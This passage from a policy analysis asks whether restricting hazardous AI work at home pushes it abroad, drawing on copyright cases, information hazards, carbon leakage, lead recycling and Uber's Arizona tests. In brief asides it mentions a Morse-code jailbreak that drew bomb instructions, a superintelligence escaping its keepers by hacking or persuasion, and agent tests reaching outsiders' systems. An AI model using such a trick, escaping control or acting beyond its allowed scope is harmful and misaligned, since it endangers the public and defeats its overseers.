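An order based on nationality is a serious obstacle to relocation. If Anthropic had moved the two models to a data centre in London before 12 June, its British employees there would still have lost access. The company could have kept only Americans working on the models, which would defeat much of the purpose of going abroad. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could keep serving Americans under a similar order, which might make that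 order less disruptive and easier for the government to maintain.

The order also gave companies a new reason to leave. An opinion piece in CounterPunch urged AI firms to move their legal seats and operations to countries that would promise not to interfere. No company is known to have done so, and any that did would face the obstacles Redwood Research described.

CounterPunch also argues that the order violated the First Amendment, because a court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a 1990s case about encryption software, that computer code is speech. That precedent is weaker than the article suggests, because the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case and never issued another. It is also far from clear that judges would treat model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person wrote, like the source code in *Bernstein*.

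Anthropic's draft bill would make another suspension harder. Only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, at the Commerce Department's request, and only for an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1bn in damage. This would give developers more certainty at home, and so less reason to leave, but it would also take away a power officials can use to stop them from leaving.

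### What copyright cases show about training location

Courts have hardly begun to consider where a model was trained under AI safety law, but they have had to do so in copyright cases. Getty Images, which owns a large photo library, sued Stability AI in the English High Court over its image-generating model, Stable Diffusion. Stability did not deny copying Getty's photographs for training, but argued that none of the copying took place in the United Kingdom.

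This mattered because copyright is territorial. Stability is a British company, but American law governs copying done in the United States, whoever does it. Getty brought a separate case there. It also pursued the English claim because some of Stability's employees and contractors worked in Britain, so some of the copying might have happened in Britain.

Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* describes how hard it was to prove where the training had happened, because the process was complex and Stability had limited records. At trial, Stability's witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that the company had done all the training on cloud servers outside Britain, without anyone needing to download the datasets into the country. Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial.

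The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can avoid British copyright law by training outside the UK. This is probably right when all the copying happens abroad, but the High Court did not rule on the question in Getty's case. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that when the judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on another point, she had the order record that Getty had withdrawn the training claim and that the court had not decided it. A claimant with better evidence of copying in Britain could still win.

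Most of Stability's training and development took place in the United States, where computers were plentiful, and the case is also no evidence that the company went abroad to avoid British law. But it shows that a company can benefit unintentionally from training abroad, and that poor records can help it. A safety regulator would face the same difficulty if its powers depended on proving where each stage of training occurred.

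Getty also argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an "infringing copy", which would have made the location of training much less important. English law forbids importing or dealing in infringing copies, and an imported article can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. In its judgment of 4 November 2025, the High Court accepted that an article can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But it held that the model was not an infringing copy, because the weights do not store Getty's photographs.

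Getty took this point to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as current on 23 November. If Getty wins, a company could train a model anywhere but might be unable to offer it in Britain. The appeal won't settle whether the training itself would have been lawful in Britain.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court took a different view of what a model contains, finding that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of popular German songs in a form that users could reproduce. Mondaq's *AI And Copyright* reports that the court held OpenAI liable both for the lyrics inside the models and for the chatbot's output. If a model contains a copy, anyone who brings the model into a country also brings in the copy, so training abroad offers much less protection against copyright claims.

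India has gone further. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi over the use of its reports, and OpenAI objected that its training servers were outside India. OpenAI cited the Getty case, although the English court had never ruled on the training claim. Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) explains that the Delhi High Court rejected the objection on 24 July 2026. The court treated storage on American servers as the last step in a process that included accessing ANI's work from India and producing answers for Indian users. It reasoned that infringers could otherwise avoid Indian law by moving that last step abroad.

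In OpenAI's favour, the court refused to grant ANI interim relief and took the preliminary view that the training was fair dealing, which Indian copyright law allows. Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India’s Copyright Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed on 21 November against the finding that Indian law applied, with a hearing due on 5 December. OpenAI argues that training happens entirely outside India and that merely accessing content does not infringe copyright.

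The EU has tried to legislate for AI training done abroad. Article 53 of the AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright owners' right to opt out of having their works mined for data. According to Recital 106, this requirement should apply wherever the model was trained, so that no provider gains an advantage from lower copyright standards elsewhere.

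A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself, and Article 53 requires providers to have a policy. So the Act does not clearly make copying in Virginia an infringement of EU copyright. A regulator could act against a provider without a proper policy, but a photographer who sued over the copying might face the same territorial objection that Getty did. The EU's method is still the more useful model for safety rules because it makes selling in the EU conditional on what the developer did abroad, and a regulator can ask for a policy without having to work out where each file was copied.

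### Activities that remain uncovered after a move

The table below assumes that a company keeps its head office in California, has no staff in the EU or New York, and moves each activity to a country with no AI rules of its own. If the company also moved its head office and stopped selling in California, SB 53 would be hard to enforce against it.

Testing is the least regulated of the four activities. California requires a large frontier developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risks, and may fine it for departing from its plan, but a foreign contractor that runs the tests is not a frontier developer and so does not have these duties. American export law may restrict who can read a model's dangerous answers, but it does not require the tests to be run in a secure laboratory or on a reliable simulated network. If the company never releases the model, none of these laws requires it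 to get a government's approval for the training run or the test on safety grounds.

| Activity moved abroad | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US export law | English copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Not covered unless the company also places the model on the EU market | Covered by the company's own plan; no approval needed | Not covered unless the company also uses or releases the model in New York | Chips and technology may need a licence; no safety standard | Probably not covered if all copying happens abroad |
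| Internal use | Probably not covered if no output reaches the EU | Covered by the plan and regular summaries | Not covered unless the company also uses or releases the model in New York | An order can bar foreign staff | Probably not covered |
| Testing before release | Mostly excluded | Plan covers the developer; contractor not covered | Not covered unless the company also uses or releases the model in New York | Sharing controlled results may need a licence; no safety standard | Probably not covered |
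| Release | Covered if the model enters the EU market | Covered | Covered if people can use the model in New York | An order can bar foreign users | Depends on the Getty appeal |

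## How the kind of hazard changes who wants the work moved

A government could close these gaps by forbidding the work at home, but some of the harm may still reach it from abroad. How much does so depends on how the harm spreads, and knowledge spreads very easily. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it.

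Bostrom uses "data hazard" for the danger from specific data, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Model weights fit this description, since a thief needs the exact numbers. An "idea hazard" doesn't depend on such detail. The idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code. An evaluator who found that trick could reveal it in one sentence of conversation, however well the AI developer protected its files.

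Even public knowledge can create what Bostrom calls an "attention hazard". Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and saves time by learning which are the most promising. A report that ranked published laboratory methods by how much a model helped novices with them could create this hazard. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed transcripts of evaluations might reveal hazardous information, and suggest redacting them or restricting the riskiest reports. A ban can draw attention too. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary infers that the idea is valuable. If a law banned one particular experiment, adversaries would learn which experiment the government feared.

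Bostrom also distinguishes a "robot hazard" from an "artificial intelligence hazard". A robot hazard comes mostly from a machine's physical abilities, as with an autonomous vehicle loaded with missiles. An artificial intelligence hazard comes mostly from a program's intelligence, whatever equipment it starts with. His example is a superintelligence that can only exchange text with its human keepers but escapes by hacking or by persuading them. The vehicle has to be near the people it harms, whereas a program with an internet connection can act on another continent.

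### How each kind of harm travels

Some AI work creates local physical hazards. A data centre's diesel generators emit soot that people living nearby breathe. Testing a self-driving car on a road endangers the people using that road. If a company moves the generators or the car to another country, people there bear the risk instead.

Other physical hazards can spread. If a contagious pathogen escaped from a laboratory, travellers could carry it abroad within days. Distance would give the home state some time to prepare, and possibly a chance to keep the disease out.

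Distance gives no such protection against informational hazards like stolen weights or a dangerous finding. It also gives little protection when an AI agent attacks computers over the internet, because the harm falls wherever its targets are. Several tests in 2026 reached outsiders' systems in this way. Unlike a leaked file, an agent may be possible to switch off, and the company running the data centre is in the best position to do it. The data centre's location can therefore affect how long an attack lasts, even if it doesn't affect who the victims are.

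One project can involve several of these hazards. Sending a virology trial abroad moves the danger of a spill, but if the trial produced a working protocol for making a dangerous virus, that protocol would threaten the home country as much as one written there.

In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) sorted pollution in a similar way to ask which level of government should set environmental standards. He treated drinking water as a mostly local matter, because its quality depends on what people do nearby, and argued that local governments could set their own standards for it. Climate change is at the other extreme. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, so no place controls its own climate and the problem requires a global solution. Most pollution lies between these extremes. Smoke, for example, harms the town that produces it and also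 drifts over the next one.

Oates adds that a global pollutant need not harm everyone equally, and that warming affects some regions far more than others. A pollutant is global if moving its source doesn't change who suffers. Leaked weights may likewise do much more damage in one country than in another, but the damage in each is roughly the same whether they leaked from California or Malaysia.

### What a ban is worth to the home state

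A ban spares the home state its share of the harm from work at home, but the home state may still suffer some harm from work that moves abroad. The harm it avoids is

*s₁H₁ − p × s₂H₂*

where *H₁* is the expected harm if the developer does the work at home and *H₂* the expected harm if it does the work abroad. The home state's shares of these harms are *s₁* and *s₂*, and *p* is the displacement probability. All the figures below are illustrative, and none is an estimate of a real hazard.

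Suppose a local physical hazard causes an expected harm of 100. The home state bears 90% of it if the work stays and 5% if the work leaves, and half of the projects would leave. A ban then avoids

*0.9 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 87.5*

which is nearly all of the 90 that the home state would otherwise suffer.

For an informational hazard, suppose the home state bears 20% of the harm wherever the work happens. The host has weaker security, which makes a leak likelier and raises the total harm to 150. With the same displacement probability, a ban avoids only

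*0.2 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 150 = 5*

If the displacement probability rises to 0.8, the harm from abroad grows to 24 and the result is −4, so the ban leaves the home state's residents worse off than having no rule.

The ban breaks even when the two terms are equal:

*p = s₁H₁ ÷ s₂H₂ = 20 ÷ 30 = ⅔*

If moving the work doesn't change the home state's share of the harm, the share cancels out and the break-even point is *H₁ ÷ H₂*. A country that bears 1% of the harm has the same break-even point as one that bears half, because the point depends only on how much more dangerous the work becomes abroad. If the harm doubles, a ban backfires once more than half of the projects move. If the host's security is as good as the home state's, a ban can't backfire, though it achieves nothing if every project moves. A government considering a ban therefore needs to know how good security is in the likely host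 countries, as well as how many projects would move there.

| Kind of hazard | Home state's harm if the work stays | Home state's harm if all of it moves | Break-even displacement probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local physical | 90% of 100 = 90 | 5% of 100 = 5 | None |
| Physical, able to spread | 50% of 100 = 50 | 20% of 150 = 30 | None |
| Informational | 20% of 100 = 20 | 20% of 150 = 30 | ⅔ |
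| Remote action | 30% of 100 = 30 | 30% of 150 = 45 | ⅔ |

"None" means that the ban protects the home state even if every project moves. The row for a spreading hazard is for a disease that health services can slow. If it were contagious enough to reach every country anyway, the home state's share would hardly depend on where the outbreak began, and the figures would look like those for an informational hazard.

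The home state's interest can also differ from the world's. If every project with a local hazard moved, the home state would still avoid a harm of 85, but total harm would stay at 100 because that harm would fall on people elsewhere. A government that cares only about its own residents may therefore push a local hazard abroad even though the world gains nothing. If the hazard is informational and the home state bears a constant share of the harm, a ban raises or lowers harm at home and worldwide together.

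### Which countries would accept the work

A host government that cares about its own residents would accept the work if the benefit exceeded its share of the harm. Suppose the work would bring the country 5 in wages, fees and taxes. If a local hazard would cause 90 in harm there, the government should refuse. If an informational hazard would cause 150 in harm worldwide, a small country that would bear 1% of it would expect to lose only 1.5 and should accept. A large country that would bear 20% would expect to lose 30 and should refuse. A country should accept if its share is below 5 ÷ 150, or about 3.3%.

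The displacement probability therefore depends on the hazard. If potential hosts protect their residents, a ban on work with a local hazard will mostly stop it, because no other country will want to host it. Countries are more likely to accept work with an informational hazard, and the developer needs only one host. If ten small countries each had a 30% chance of accepting, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. In practice, a powerful home government might pressure all ten at once, and they could well all refuse.

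Small countries have a similar reason to become tax havens. *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993) models tax competition between two countries of different sizes. In such models, according to Verdonck, the small country usually sets a lower sales tax than the large one. Suppose a country with a million shoppers cuts its tax from 20 to 18 on each purchase. It gives up 2 million from its own shoppers, but if half a million foreigners come to buy, it collects 9 million from them. A country with ten million shoppers would give up 20 million to collect the same 9 million. The small country loses less because it has fewer taxpayers of its own, just as a small host has few residents for an informational hazard to harm.

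Kanbur and Keen found that uncoordinated tax competition hurts both countries more when they differ in size. But the small country would lose if both adopted any common tax rate between the two they would set separately, so it has a reason to resist such an agreement. A small country earning money from hazardous AI work would have a similar reason to resist common safety rules, unless the rules reduced its own risk enough to make up for the lost income.

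The effect of a country's size depends on what else differs between the countries. Yaşar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, extended the model to let producer prices differ and found several possible outcomes, including some in which shoppers from the small country buy in the large one. Large countries have a similar advantage in AI because they have most of the chips, so small countries are more plausible hosts for tests and modest post-training than for frontier pre-training.

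*Which countries become tax havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) found that about 15% of countries were tax havens. Most had fewer than a million people, and they were generally richer than other countries and unusually well governed. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, the chance of being a tax haven rose from 26% to 61% as the quality of its government improved from the level of Brazil to that of Portugal. American companies' investment also responded far more to low taxes in well-governed countries than in badly governed ones, presumably because a low tax rate is worth little to an investor who can't rely on the courts.

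Dharmapala and Hines acknowledge that such evidence is hard to interpret, because countries don't get good or bad governments at random, and other differences between them may matter. They controlled for many of these, including income and geography. If the finding carries over to AI, the permissive regimes that attract developers may be orderly and have honest officials. A developer whose weights are worth billions would want a host that didn't steal them. The harm abroad might then be closer to 100 than to 150, and a ban would be less likely to backfire. But honest courts don't guarantee good computer security, and a developer that left home to save money on safeguards would probably spend less on them in the host country.

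The tax analogy also has a weakness. Dharmapala and Hines explain that a small country gains little from taxing foreign investors, because they can take their money elsewhere and the tax ends up lowering local wages and land prices. For the same reason, a small country can't make a foreign developer bear the cost of strict safety rules. But exempting a developer from safety rules might lead to people being poisoned or infected, which a tax exemption doesn't, so a host has more reason to hesitate, especially if the hazard is local.

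### Keeping the work at home on conditions

A government that fears a ban would backfire can allow the work on condition that the developer makes it safer. Suppose the conditions in the informational example reduce the harm at home from 100 to 60, and 10% of the projects leave anyway. The home state's expected harm is then

*0.2 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 150) = 13.8*

With no rule, the harm would be 20. With a ban, it would be 15 if half of the projects moved and 24 if 80% did. The ban is better than the conditions only if fewer than 46% of the projects would move. This result depends on the conditions working. If they reduced the harm by only 10%, they would compare much less well with a ban.

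The home state could instead try to make the work safer abroad, using its power over its own companies, its market or the chips. If that reduced the harm abroad from 150 to 100, a ban with a displacement probability of 0.8 would avoid a harm of 4 instead of adding 4. The previous section's table suggests that this would be difficult for a test that leads to no product. Keeping the work at home also lets the government inspect it and shut it down.

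*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, similarly argues that overly strict and broad rules could deny British citizens the technology's benefits without reducing global risk much, while doing nothing would leave them exposed with few tools to defend themselves. Britain hosts little frontier training, so banning it there would prevent little harm even if nobody relocated. Britain could still set rules for the tests that companies bring there, but it would lose that ability if it banned them.

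### Governments that disregard the harm

The derivation for hosts assumes that governments care about their residents. Oates assumes the same for local pollution, and calls it puzzling that a government would accept pollution whose harm to its residents exceeds the benefit. He explains that if a government can raise money only by taxing mobile businesses, it loses revenue whenever one leaves, so it has a reason to keep its environmental rules too lax. Governments may also relax rules strategically to compete with their neighbours. This kind of competition is often called a race to the bottom.

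There is some evidence of such a race to the bottom. Konisky and Woods examined how American states enforced federal rules on surface mining and air pollution over 35 years. They found that, as the theory predicts, states relaxed enforcement when their competitors were more lenient but didn't tighten it when their competitors did. The study covers enforcement within one country, where businesses can move easily, so it may overstate how strongly national governments would react.

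A host might accept even a local hazard if it gave less than full weight to the harm to its residents. In the example above, with a benefit of 5 and a harm of 90, it would accept only if it counted less than about 6% of the harm. That is extreme for a government that understands the risk, but much less so for one that has never heard of it or whose officials receive the benefit themselves. A developer could also offer more money. It would have to pay less for a smaller hazard, so hosts may well accept generator exhaust even if they would refuse a laboratory working with a dangerous virus.

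### Uneven harm and shared benefits

Treating informational harm as independent of location is a simplification. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even well-governed states remain exposed to failures elsewhere, because AI systems share data, infrastructure and supply chains across borders. Harmful outputs from one system can also end up in another's training data. But the paper describes the exposure as uneven, partly because governments differ so much in their ability to audit and monitor AI. A small country with weak hospitals and old computers could bear well over 1% of a worldwide harm. If it would bear 4% of a harm of 150, its loss would be 6, and it should refuse the work for a benefit of 5.

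Moving the work can also change who obtains the information. If the host is friendly with the home state's enemies, a leak there may be more dangerous to the home state than a leak at home. Suppose the move therefore raised the home state's share from 20% to 30%. If half the projects left, the ban would avoid 20 and add 22.5, and the break-even displacement probability would fall from two thirds to 44%.

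The calculations so far also leave out the benefits of the work, which can be large for tests. A finding about a model's weaknesses can help every country where people use the model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that compatible testing methods would let countries build on one another's results, but cautions that a precise measure of a dangerous capability could guide someone trying to develop it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) makes a similar point about methods for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities. Sharing them would let more national safety institutes run tests, but a leak would help malicious users.

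If the tests in the informational example also produced knowledge worth 40 to the world, the home state's 20% share would be 8. Under a ban that moved half of the tests abroad, the home state would lose 4 of those 8 if the foreign evaluators published their results, so the ban would still leave it 1 better off. If they kept the results secret, it would lose all 8 and end up 3 worse off. A developer that moved a test to avoid scrutiny probably wouldn't be eager to publish. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to proceed as if it didn't exist, because the benefits of knowledge are so large. That seems right for most AI safety research, but less obviously so for a working recipe for a pandemic virus.

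Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, so a regulator has some reason to be sceptical when a developer says its test results are too dangerous to show anyone.

### Delay as a benefit

A ban can be worthwhile even if it only slows the work down. The developer has to find a host, sign contracts and move its files or staff, and by then software companies may have fixed the flaws that the model could exploit, or health agencies may have stocked a vaccine. Suppose such preparation reduced the harm abroad from 150 to 120. With a displacement probability of 0.8, the ban would change from a loss of 4 to a small gain:

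*0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 120 = 0.8*

The delay caused by a ban helps most when defenders know what they are preparing for, and least when the work can be moved in a day, as might be the case for a test that needs only a login. The delay could even do harm if it let a less careful competitor reach the same capability first.

### Carbon leakage

Carbon emissions are a physical hazard whose harm is global. If one country charges its factories for emissions, production may move to countries that don't. Economists call the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere carbon leakage, and express it as a percentage of the reduction at home. At 100%, the policy doesn't reduce global emissions at all. The equivalent rate for an informational hazard with a constant home share is *p × H₂ ÷ H₁*. In the example above, this rate is 75% when half of the projects move and 120% when 80% do.

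*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews studies of schemes that make companies hold tradable permits for their emissions. Leakage rates in 25 modelling studies ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of about 27%. At that mean, almost three quarters of the reduction at home would remain after counting the increase in emissions elsewhere. Leakage fell by about 4.7 percentage points for every extra 10 points of the world's emissions that a scheme covered. It was about 9 points lower when governments added measures against it, such as a carbon charge on imports.

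Some models give much higher leakage rates. Babiker's *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (2005) found rates as high as 130%, meaning that rich countries' climate policies would increase global emissions. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) attributes the high rates to assumptions such as increasing returns to scale, which encourage companies to concentrate production in one place because large plants are cheaper per unit. It also cites studies arguing that such outcomes are unlikely in practice. Frontier training has large economies of scale too, so an all-or-nothing move is easier to imagine there than in an industry of small workshops.

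Studies of what companies actually did found less leakage than most of the models predicted, at least in trade. Chen and colleagues combined three such studies and found no statistically significant effect on international trade. But most of the evidence comes from the early years of the EU's scheme, when generous free permits kept costs low for vulnerable industries, so it can't show how companies would respond to a more expensive rule.

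Across four studies, Chen and colleagues found that permit schemes led companies to invest more outside the regulated area. The effect was stronger in industries that could move easily or needed less capital, so AI tests resemble those industries more than pre-training does. In China's pilot schemes, some regulated companies shifted emissions to sister companies that the schemes didn't cover. In Japan, by contrast, companies under the Tokyo and Saitama schemes also cut emissions at sites outside the schemes.

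A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, whereas model weights are more likely to leak from a badly secured data centre. The break-even displacement probability may therefore be lower for AI than for carbon. Carbon emissions also add up, so stopping half of them prevents roughly half of the harm, but a dangerous recipe may need to leak only once. If five laboratories could each discover it and a ban stopped four of them, the fifth might still cause most of the harm.

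The negative figures in the carbon models arise partly because regulated companies develop cleaner technology, which companies elsewhere then adopt. Something similar could happen with AI if strict rules at home led developers to invent and publish cheaper safeguards. Foreign developers could copy a good safeguard almost as easily as a dangerous finding, but they would also have to want to use it.

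## What happened when other hazardous work was restricted

Unlike carbon dioxide, the lead from a smelter mostly harms people who live nearby. After the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, some of the country's battery recycling moved to Mexico. There is reasonably good evidence that the shift harmed babies there.

### Lead and battery recycling

Most car batteries contain lead, which recyclers melt down and sell to battery makers. In January 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its limit on airborne lead from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.15, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen traced the effects of the change from measurements of air quality in the US to births in Mexico.

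The new limit reduced lead pollution in the United States. Near plants where lead had exceeded the limit, concentrations fell by about 44% relative to places that already met it. Some recyclers cut their emissions and others closed. Of the 15 American plants operating in 2007, 10 were still running at the end of 2014.

Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled by the end of 2014. The value added by Mexican recyclers grew 62% in the five years before 2008 and 243% between 2008 and 2013. Similar Mexican industries shrank about 2% in the later period.

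To measure the harm, Tanaka and colleagues compared mothers living within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with mothers living two to four miles away, before and after 2009. Near the plants, the share of babies weighing under 2.5 kg rose by 2 percentage points, from 9.5%. In hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mostly serve poorer families, it rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8%. They found no clear effect in private hospitals or other public ones. Their preferred analysis compares mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year, so a general decline in one hospital's care can't explain the result. But nobody systematically measured airborne lead outside Mexico City, so they had to infer lead's role from the timing and the distances.

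American output of recycled lead fell 13%, from 1.1m tonnes in 2007 to 0.96m in 2014. If it would otherwise have grown by 10%, as it had in the five years to 2007, the shortfall was about 21%. The displacement probability for the whole industry was therefore roughly 13% to 21%, and around four fifths of the work or more stayed in the United States under the stricter limit. Recyclers process at least 99% of used batteries, so very little of the lost work can have stopped altogether, and nearly all of it probably moved abroad. Other changes in the economy may account for part of the shortfall.

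The cost of compliance looks surprisingly small. Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate of a combined $9.6m a year for 14 plants. Across 1.1m tonnes, that is less than $9 a tonne, when lead sold for roughly $2,000 a tonne. An average that low would hardly justify moving. But older plants probably faced much higher costs, and an area that missed the limit could face much stricter regulation. Lower Mexican wages may also have made moving attractive already, so that a modest extra cost was enough to prompt it.

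Moving was also easy because much of what it required already existed. Johnson Controls, a large maker of car parts, had built a recycling plant in Mexico in 2004, five years before the new limit. American recyclers could close a plant and send the batteries across the border without moving the furnaces.

After several reports and press accounts about lead, Mexico's government proposed new limits on emissions from recycling plants in April 2014, and they took effect in January 2015. Mexico took six years to respond, even though the hazard was local and the victims were identifiable.

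### Why most pollution studies find little movement

Economists call a place that attracts dirty industry through weak rules a pollution haven. The World Bank's 2020 development report considered whether stricter rules and cheaper trade had driven polluters to developing countries and concluded that "this has not happened." Tanaka and colleagues offer battery recycling as a counterexample, though they agree that there is little direct evidence of polluting work moving from rich countries to poor ones.

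The reviews they cite do find some effects on trade and investment. Countries with stricter rules tend to export fewer pollution-intensive goods and import more of them. A 2010 study by Hanna found that amendments to the US Clean Air Act led companies to invest more abroad, but not disproportionately in developing countries. Several influential studies found that polluting work moved between regions of the United States, where a company can relocate without changing its currency, legal system or customers.

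The international effects are small partly because the companies with the most to gain from moving often can't. Ederington, Levinson and Minier argued in 2005 that industries with high pollution-control costs tend to be less mobile than those with low ones. A cement works, for example, needs a quarry and makes a heavy, cheap product that is expensive to ship. Battery recycling may be unusual because its pollution can be expensive to control, yet both the batteries and the lead are easy to transport.

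An average across industries can hide such an exception. If one of twenty equally sized industries lost 20% of its output and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be 1%. Governments may also write more lenient rules for industries that could easily leave, and researchers then can't observe what a strict rule would have done. The small average effects are therefore weak evidence of how a strict rule would affect an unusually mobile activity.

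Tanaka and colleagues chose their case partly because the rule changed sharply and the data were good, so 13% to 21% is not a reliable estimate of the typical rate for polluting industries.

### Uber's self-driving cars in Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began testing experimental AI-controlled Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California required. Uber argued that it didn't need one because a safety driver sat in every car. The following week, on 21 December, the state revoked the registrations of 16 cars (KQED, *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona*), and the next morning the fleet left for Arizona by truck. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had been promoting his state on social media as an alternative (Galvan 2016, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*).

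Uber declined to say whether it was reacting to California's decision. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*, considered the motive unclear because Uber already had a research partnership with the University of Arizona and Ducey had signed an order in 2015 allowing tests. ABC15, a Phoenix television station, later reported that emails showed Uber had been testing on Arizona's public roads since August 2016, four months before the dispute. California's decision probably explains why these cars left when they did, but Uber had evidently started testing in Arizona earlier for other reasons.

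Companies kept testing cars in California despite the permit requirement. By January 2019 the state had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator in the car. Uber obtained one in March 2017 and returned to San Francisco's roads. It had been able to comply all along, and by leaving it mostly avoided a delay.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents.

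The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator to take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

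The board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly, and failing to allow for people becoming inattentive when a machine usually drives well. It listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs.

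Uber made most of the decisions that mattered. It disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving. It had no safety division. In autumn 2017, months after the move, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. The checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

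The move exposed Arizona's pedestrians to the risk from those cars, and no state official reviewed the tests in advance. Arizona did not require an application for tests with an operator on board, so Uber did not submit one. CBS News' *Arizona's relationship with Uber under scrutiny* adds that neither Uber nor the state had to tell the public about the tests. California, by contrast, required trained operators who actively monitored the car, earlier testing in controlled conditions, and reports on crashes and on how often the automated system disengaged.

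It is hard to say whether those requirements would have saved Herzberg. California didn't require a second operator, and Uber already had a training course of at least three weeks and a rule against phones, so it could have met many of the conditions on paper. The board noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether state testing rules worked. Uber had also been testing in Pittsburgh while Pennsylvania had no guidance of its own. The evidence suggests that the move removed a check that might have helped, but that Uber's own failures made the tests dangerous.

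Arizona's behaviour is evidence against the idea that a host will refuse a hazard that falls on its own residents. Uber's Tempe centre provided jobs for 254 vehicle operators and 16 supervisors, while the danger was still uncertain before the crash. Eight days after Herzberg's death, Ducey suspended Uber's tests in the state, but in November 2019 other companies could still test there under the same rules. A host may therefore accept a local hazard until somebody dies, and even then may punish the company without changing the rules.

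### American stem-cell research after 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any kind of tissue. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed. The objection was moral, because creating new lines destroyed embryos. The policy left privately funded research legal. It also enabled the first federal funding for the field, according to an early version of *Growing Stem Cells* by Furman, Murray and Stern.

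Furman and colleagues used publications and citations to estimate the limit's effect. Their study, published in 2012, used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. If American stem-cell research lagged only because American science in general was slowing, the comparison group should have lagged too.

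American scientists produced 35 to 40 percent fewer papers than expected, according to a summary by ITIF (2012), a technology-policy think tank. Output recovered after 2003, and Furman and colleagues found that researchers at elite American institutions and Americans with foreign partners led the recovery.

Some of the missing work never happened, and some scientists presumably switched to other topics, so the 35 to 40 percent shortfall is not the probability that restricted work moves abroad. It would set an upper limit of 40 percent on the share that moved if all the research still counted as American had been done in the United States. But an American with a British partner can do the restricted part of a project in Britain and still publish it as American research, so some work may have moved without reducing American output. There is also some evidence that the policy encouraged independent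 research in countries without such limits.

Many scientists could stay where they were and find other funders. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, argues that the policy increased funding by prompting state governments, companies and charities to contribute. California's voters approved $3bn for stem-cell research in 2004. That money helped well-connected laboratories more than others, which fits the finding that elite institutions led the recovery.

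The comparison with AI is limited because the largest AI developers pay for their own work. A funding limit would hardly affect them, though it could matter a great deal to a university group that tests models on a government grant. How scientists adapted is more relevant. Researchers who already had foreign collaborators or other funding could respond within a few years, without any institution relocating.

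### Walter Gilbert's trip to Porton Down

Strict rules can also send work to a safer place. In 1978 Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist, wanted to copy the human insulin gene into bacteria, which might then produce insulin for people with diabetes. Many scientists feared that bacteria carrying foreign genes could escape and cause disease, so American guidelines required the highest level of physical containment for the experiment, which very few laboratories could provide.

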